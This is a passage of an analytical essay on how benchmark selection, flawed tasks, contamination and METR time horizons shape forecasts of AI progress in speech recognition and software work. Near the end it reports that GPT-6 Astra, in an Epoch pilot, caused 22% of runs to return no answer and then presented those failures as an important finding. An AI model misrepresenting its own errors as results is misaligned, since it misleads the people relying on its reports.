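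Distance from the microphone still matters even when the software is given a correct record of who spoke when. With this record, NVIDIA's live recogniser had an error rate of 12.7% on AMI meetings using a mix of the participants' headset audio and 17.8% using the distant microphone. On the CHiME-8 office meetings, the rates were 16.9% and 26.3%.

The evidence on dialects is less precise. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, finds that studies consistently report higher error rates for these speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes a study of four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest, in which error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by African American, Yakama and Chicano speakers. In another study, women who spoke minority dialects got the worst results. In the Stanford study, African American men did, so which groups fare worst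 depends partly on the systems and the recordings.

All the recordings in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 were in English, so the results don't show how well recognisers handle other languages. OpenAI found that Whisper generally made fewer errors in languages for which it had more training audio, which suggests that widely spoken languages have gained the most. NVIDIA's diarisation results are somewhat encouraging. On Mandarin meetings recorded from a distance, the new model had a diarisation error of 10.5%, compared with 11.1% on the English AMI meetings. But diarisation error measures how well the model tracks who is speaking, not how well a recogniser transcribes what they say.

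Comparisons between languages also need a human benchmark for each language. For broadcasts, interviews and meetings, *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* gives approximate human error rates of 1.3–6.3% in English, 3.1–8.3% in Arabic and 6.1–9.5% in Chinese. A machine with a 7% error rate might therefore be less accurate than people in English but as accurate as people in Chinese.

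### Hannun's forecast for 2030

Four years after his critique, Hannun made nine predictions for the end of the decade in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021). Enough time has passed to judge some of them.

He expected training on unlabelled audio to become as common in speech recognition as training on unlabelled text already was in software for written language. This has largely happened in research, as the CHiME entries show. NVIDIA's diarisation model also began with this kind of training, on 900,000 hours of audio.

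Hannun also predicted that researchers would stop publishing small improvements in word error rate on common benchmarks, "possibly much sooner" than 2030. This is only partly true so far. Switchboard has little room left for improvement, but researchers have moved to harder recordings, where they still compete for the lowest error rates. Medennikov and colleagues announced new records in November 2026.

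Another prediction had the right reasoning but the wrong solution. Hannun argued that most applications need the meaning of speech more than an exact transcript, and expected recognisers to pass on several possible wordings with a weight for each. Large language models instead cope well with a single faulty transcript. Cornell and colleagues had a large language model summarise meetings from the CHiME-8 transcripts and graded the summaries automatically. Summaries from transcripts with error rates above 50% scored about as well as those from the best transcripts, which had error rates of about 11%. A forecaster who followed only word error rate would have expected useful meeting summaries much later than they arrived.

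Hannun, who had warned against reading too much into Switchboard, was too cautious about voice assistants. He expected them to improve only incrementally by 2030, because understanding language had become a greater obstacle than recognising speech. He was right about the obstacle, but large language models, developed in a neighbouring field, overcame much of it within a few years. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and Cornell and colleagues list several models that accept speech directly.

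He also predicted that software would do 99% of transcription work by 2030, with people checking its output and handling difficult recordings. The 2022 prices make that plausible for clear telephone calls, but people would still have some work to do because software makes more errors on recordings such as those of dinner parties.

### Was it a level gap or a rate gap?

Calls between friends show a level gap. With the word error rate as the chance of getting a word wrong, the odds of an error were about twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard for three record systems in a row:

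| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 2.0 |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% | 2.0 |

The three results span only about a year, but they agree with IBM's finding that its improvements helped by similar amounts on six telephone tests.

Speech recognition at dinner parties started much further behind, but it has improved about as fast as it did on telephone calls. On Switchboard, the error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 8.0% in 2015, which cut the odds of an error by an average of about 10% a year. The best dinner-party error rate fell from 46.6% in 2018 to just above 30% in 2024, which also cut the odds by about 10% a year. True progress was probably faster, since the later systems had to work out the speaker turns themselves and were penalized for getting them wrong.

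Recognition has also improved somewhat faster on the dinner-party recordings than on Switchboard since the parity claim. The lowest published word error rate on Switchboard fell from 5.5% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2022, a drop of about 5% a year in the odds of an error. Mistakes in the reference transcripts explain part of this slowdown, because a correctly recognised word counts as an error if the reference is wrong. These results show no sign of a rate gap, in which the harder condition would fall further and further behind.

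If the error rate at dinner parties fell by 10% a year, it would not reach the 5.5% that IBM achieved on Switchboard in 2017 until the early 2040s. The recent gains in diarisation could shorten that wait considerably. But the past pace also depended on deliberate work, including a public set of recordings, several competitions and training on other dinner parties, so a condition that nobody records or tests may not improve at the same rate.

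The Stanford study measured the dialect gap at one date, and later studies used different speakers and systems. Running current recognisers on the same interviews would show whether error rates have fallen as fast for Black speakers as for white speakers.

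## How choosing test tasks changes a benchmark score

Coding benchmarks show the effects of selection more directly than speech tests do, because their creators published each step of the selection and other researchers later re-examined the selected tasks. The most influential is SWE-bench, in which an AI model is given a real software project's code and a report of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced it, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best score on its most popular subset, SWE-bench Verified, was 80.9%, an increase that reflects both a change in the tasks and enormous improvement in the models.

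### From 90,000 code changes to 500 tasks

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report a bug or request a feature by opening an *issue*. Programmers try to resolve issues by submitting a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept 2,294, or one in 39.

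OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company chose a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks. It had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem.

| Filter | What remained | Real work it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 popular open-source Python projects | About 90,000 pull requests | Private or neglected code, other programming languages |
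| Merged, resolves an issue, changes the project's tests | Not stated | Rejected proposals, work that nobody wrote up as an issue, most documentation |
| At least one test fails before the change and passes after it; the software installs and runs | 2,294 tasks | Reorganising code without changing what it does, software that is hard to set up |
| Clear description and fair tests | About 540 of the 1,699 reviewed, of which OpenAI used 500 | Vague requests, work whose goal emerges in discussion |

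Each filter had a good reason. Popular projects have better tests, for example, and a bug fix can't be checked automatically without a test that fails before it and passes after it. But together the filters favour short, well-described repairs with a known solution. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can judge if a change is needed, since every remaining issue led to a change that the maintainers accepted.

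### Why the cleaner subset gave higher scores

Many of the tasks OpenAI removed were nearly impossible. In one, a user asked why a setting in the scikit-learn library had no effect. To pass, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions.

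GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in Verified. Some of this increase came from an easier mix, because the share of tasks that would take a developer more than an hour fell from 22% to 9%. But in the weighted-sum model, even if GPT-4o solved none of the long tasks, moving 13% of the weight to shorter ones would add less than 3 of the 17 points.

OpenAI also found that scores rose within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which a change in the proportions of those groups could not cause. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, scores within each group stayed about the same, so its higher overall score came from having a larger share of easier tasks. Verified was therefore the more accurate measure of how often a model could fix a clearly described bug, and the original benchmark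 had understated it.

Verified was a worse sample of long work, however. OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could, but only 45 of the roughly 377 in its sample (12%) made it into Verified, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks are presumably harder to describe completely and to test fairly. Only three tasks in Verified take more than four hours, so a forecaster can learn little from it about projects lasting days.

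Clear descriptions can also give away part of the solution. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks in Verified whose solutions the models had probably not seen in training. The top ten entries on the public leaderboard all solved the same 61 of these tasks, and the issue hinted at the solution in 21 of them. All ten entries failed another 25 tasks, none of which contained such a hint. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check from 2024, which found that the issue or its comments contained the answer for about a third of successful solutions.

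### Whether maintainers would accept the solutions

A project may not want a change even if it passes the tests. For a study published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, as they would any pull request. Two maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified.

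Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also asked them to review 47 of the original solutions without saying that humans had written them. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The earlier finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the solutions that pass the tests comes from this adjusted difference. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

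The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Models passed the tests as often on METR's sample as on the whole of Verified, but the gap varied so much between these three projects that the average gap for all twelve could be quite different.

Reviewers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
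- The change broke other code.
- The change did not fix the problem.

Rejections for poor code might only mean that maintainers are fussy, but rejections for the other two reasons mean that the tests missed real faults. The mix of reasons also changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but reviewers more often found that its solutions did not work. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more solutions whose only fault was poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

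The evidence that acceptance also improved more slowly is weak. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. Percentage points are also a poor scale for comparing rates, for the reasons given earlier. The study does establish a large difference in level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 8 minutes when measured by acceptance, compared with 50 minutes when measured by the automated score.

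METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems with code quality. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, and its successors may write code that maintainers like better. But METR made the review easier for the models in one way, by telling reviewers not to object when a change lacked new tests.

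### Flawed tasks in Verified and its successor

Many flawed tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified even after three developers had checked every task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

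The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked things that the description did not specify. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three faults.

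The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tasks are bound to be common among those. Even if all the other tasks were sound, 16% of Verified would be flawed, which is more than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated.

Flawed tasks make progress look slower when scores are already high. The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's report. If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%. Success on the other 418 tasks would then have risen from about 90% to 97%, and the odds of success would have grown 3.5-fold, compared with 1.4-fold when calculated from the raw scores.

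But models had also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail that the task description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this detail from the project's later release notes. The last few points on Verified could therefore reflect better programming or better recall, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

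OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these flaws raised scores instead of lowering them. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, so at least 105 of those were tasks the reviewers considered broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and this was the problem reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. On tasks with overly strict tests, a model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. The 30% of tasks that are broken cannot explain the whole 57-point rise in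 eight months, but they make the final score of 80.3% hard to interpret.

The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite with an early setup and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions a significant upgrade to its setup in February 2026, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a jump in scores at that date as an improvement in the models.

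### Answers and similar tasks in the training data

SWE-bench tasks and their solutions come from public projects. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. Each of the three could reproduce the human-written solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number.

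A model that remembers a solution might have been able to solve the task without it. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it to do the same thing in a different way. A programmer who understood the code should still have been able to fix it, but GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. GPT-5.1 lost 8.4 points and DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost 6.0. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues had little or no effect.

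New names might make code harder to follow, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the new names. This supports the view that familiarity had helped on Verified, although 19 is a small number of tasks. Even when both sets were renamed, the model did far worse on the new tasks than on Verified. Memory can explain only part of that difference, and the new tasks were probably also harder.

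Wu and colleagues measured contamination in another way. They checked that the model had probably trained on a project, then removed every task whose solution was still in that project's code when the model's training data ended. The overall scores of the ten best entries on Verified fell by 5–12% of their original values. Scores on tasks that take one to four hours fell by more than 20%, though only 21 to 25 such tasks were left. Removing tasks may also have changed the mix of tasks in ways unrelated to memorization.

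Their results suggest that contamination affected the level of the scores more than the trend:

| Best entry on Verified | All tasks | Tasks judged clean | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4 (released 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 2.0 |
| With Doubao-Seed (top of the leaderboard, 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 1.3 |

Between these two entries, the odds of success rose about 13-fold on all tasks and about 20-fold on those that Wu and colleagues judged clean. The clean sets were small and differed from each other, so the gap between the two figures may mean little. But there is no sign here that memorised answers produced the growth, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still reflected real improvement.

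Contamination also affects benchmarks outside coding. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in law.

Developers can remove leaked answers and still train on tasks that closely resemble the test. Jimenez and colleagues did this openly in 2023. They collected 19,000 issues and solutions from 37 other Python projects and used them to train CodeLlama, an open model that had mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code when asked to edit a project. When the researchers told the models which files to edit, the trained version solved 91 tasks, compared with 110 for Claude 2, the best model in their main test. When the models had to find the files with a search tool, the trained version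 solved 0.7% of tasks and Claude 2 solved 2.0%.

None of the test projects were in the training data, so the model had learned a skill rather than the answers. But that skill was editing Python projects in response to GitHub issues, and the score doesn't show how much the model had improved at anything else. Such training material is now plentiful. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a collection of about 580,000 candidate tasks in many programming languages, all from pull requests that added or changed tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading platforms for running benchmarks also serve as platforms for reinforcement learning.

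Newer benchmarks address parts of the problem. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a version that began with issues created after January 2024, which protects against memorisation only until developers train models on newer data. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks that involve reorganising existing code, which SWE-bench had filtered out. Experts deliberately left the task descriptions incomplete, restoring some of the ambiguity that OpenAI had removed. A detailed marking scheme supplements the tests, but the solutions still come from public code. *SWE Atlas* also mentions that Anthropic now screens three SWE-bench versions for tasks its models may have memorised and excludes those tasks from its headline scores.

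### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Some benchmark designers instead select questions that AI models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions in many academic fields. Its organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Early scores were therefore low by design and understated how much the models knew about these fields.

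Scores can rise suddenly on a test that keeps only the questions an earlier model got wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and the best model answers 800 of them correctly. The organisers keep the other 200, so that model scores 0% on the finished test. If its successor can answer 900 of the original questions, including the same 800, it scores 50% on the finished test, although accuracy on the full set has risen only from 80% to 90%. The score can rise even without any improvement, because a model that missed a question by bad luck may get it right the next time.

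Humanity's Last Exam stated in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% on the benchmark by the end of that year. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, so the forecast was only slightly too fast. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Selecting questions that a model fails also selects for mistakes in the answer key, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key and the model is right about 80% of the other 950. The organisers would then keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. Something like this may have happened with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers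 are likely wrong.

Benchmarks can also understate ability by leaving out tasks that cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent one such task, to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. One success is enough to show that an agent could do the task, but not to estimate how often it would succeed.

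*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, uses questions chosen because people find them easy but AI models sometimes get them wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A question that all five models answered correctly 98% of the time would still have a one-in-three chance of passing it, because the models make 20 attempts in total.

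The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

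Requiring repeated success lowers any score below 100%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt, for example, has an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who wants a model to work unsupervised, because a job with 20 such steps would succeed only 54% of the time if every step had to be right. But 85.8% probably understates these models' consistency on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues left out the questions that no model in their panel ever got wrong.

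## Progress on checkable tasks and on work that needs judgment

Scores on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are percentages, which become less informative as the best models approach 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because it measures an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete, from seconds to weeks of human work. Bengio and colleagues used it to forecast that agents will finish projects lasting days by 2030. But most of the tasks used to measure it have results that a computer can check, and there is much less evidence about work that only a person can judge.

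### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks from software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Others take minutes or hours. For example, repairing the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

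The estimate has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a human time.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure.
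3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon.
4. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend.

The curve is the logistic one described earlier, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here s is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR later put the average β at about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

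| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 65% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 220 minutes | 35% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

So o3 would fail many tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some that are much longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. In this example it is 22 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, but the researchers did not think they had enough data to estimate even a 95% horizon with confidence.

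GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person two seconds. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Requiring more reliability therefore shortened the horizon but barely changed how fast it grew.

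### Why the growth rate is more certain than the horizon

A time horizon depends heavily on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on a few issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the code's maintainers did, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. An agent with a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would therefore have a horizon of only 3 to 12 minutes based on maintainers' times. The shorter figure is more relevant to a company that wants to replace staff who know its systems well.

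*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor changes every model's horizon by that factor too.

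Errors that affect long and short tasks differently can change the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, which assume a programmer who knows the project, are too low mainly for the easy tasks. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons recently grew faster than METR's plot shows.

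### Messier tasks and stricter grading

Much real work is less well-defined and self-contained than the tasks in METR's original suite. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated the tasks that take longer than about a minute on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or has an environment that changes while the agent works. The tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16.

Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau, so messiness seems to lower performance without slowing improvement. This supports extrapolating the trend, but only over a narrow range, because a suite with an average messiness score of 3.2 has few tasks near the messy end of the scale. In the weighted-sum model, the messiest difficulty groups are still nearly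 empty. Kwa and colleagues therefore say that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

They also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 transcripts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1, a newer OpenAI model, did so in 2 of 32. Models had become much better at noticing a mistake and trying something else, but they still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information they had not been given. The ability to recover from mistakes helps less when a bad decision produces no error message.

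Automatic tests can miss faults in an agent's work even when the task is realistic. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on 18 real software tasks from an earlier trial with experienced open-source developers. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but a human reviewer found none of its code ready to merge. Common faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. METR's later study with project maintainers, described in the previous section, used more models and found a smaller but still large difference between test results and reviewers' judgments. Because the first comparison used a single agent, it cannot show whether code quality was improving more slowly than test scores.

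### Software, computer use and driving

The earlier examples of a level gap in computer use and a rate gap in driving come from a July 2025 analysis in which METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks to see whether its own suite was unusual. Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR combined that score with estimates of how long each task takes a person and assumed a β of 0.6. Some of these time estimates were rough. For a contest mathematics test, a METR researcher estimated how long people should spend on each question, partly from having taken the exam several times.

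| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR's own suite, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, was typical of the first row. The horizon for computer use was only a minute or two. Poor tools may explain part of this gap. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking alone might not have closed much of the gap, though, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, which let them read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it.

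Tesla's software is the only case in the comparison that comes from real use instead of a benchmark. Over three years, a doubling time of 20 months multiplies performance by about 3.5, and a doubling time of four months multiplies it by 512. But driving differs from software in many other ways, and METR measured it by how long the system drives between failures. One case is not enough to tell which difference matters or to conclude that progress outside benchmarks is slow in general.

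Time horizons do not suit every task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. That figure is a poor measure of its ability, since a question about a long film can be as simple as one about a short clip. Similarly, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

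METR acknowledged that it could not tell whether benchmarks and real work differ in the level of AI capability or in how fast it improves. It also gave two reasons why its benchmarks might exaggerate the general pace of progress. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. OSWorld was the only benchmark METR counted as clearly having a short horizon, so the comparison offered little evidence about whether fields that start far behind catch up or stagnate.

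### A new suite in November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with an enlarged suite, and most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. A month later, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks available, and Understanding AI reports that METR could place its horizon only between 5 and 66 hours.

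Even so, caution about the trend led to error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. She expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, slightly more than the long-run trend implied, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within two months, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

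Kinniment and colleagues published their new suite on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task lengths grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.4-fold under the 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon has grown about eightfold since January, although the change of suite makes this comparison rough.

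The update also tested judgment directly, with tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

Sources differ on how well models design evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-written designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgment. The most natural reading of these accounts is that the best models have come close to an acceptable standard without producing a design that METR would want to use. They therefore still fell short of a competent colleague on this task in the same month that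 they could finish a week of checkable work.

METR makes the same distinction when it assesses single models. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) called the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Claude Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for AI models in general with a different test, InnovationEval.

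### Agents on real work at OpenAI

AI companies can observe how agents perform on work that employees actually need done. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) measured this in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed without human help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

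The agents did badly at one kind of programming, so this contrast is not simply between coding and judgment. Real programming tasks can depend on a large system that the agent does not know, and success may require more than passing a test.

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far shorter than the working-week horizon in METR's update. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what this means. The models could be weaker at messy work, or the difference could arise because employees measure a task by how long it takes an expert insider. The contractor comparison shows that an outsider can take many times longer. Employees may also keep easy jobs for quick, informal requests and give agents a harder mix.

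The 80% horizon needs even more care. Naam's benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than taking it from a METR measurement. When he compares the same models, the ratio is 33.

Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees assign cannot be done, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. Impossible tasks may well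 be having some effect like this at OpenAI, where the 50% horizon seems to be more than ten times the 80% horizon, compared with the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found. If so, part of the gap that Naam found could come from the tasks rather than the agents.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI built a test from jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded their output with a rubric listing requirements it would expect an employee to meet.

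*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work scored below 100%, the level at which Epoch could hand the task over, and Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while an Epoch designer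 made a clean, simple chart.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee.

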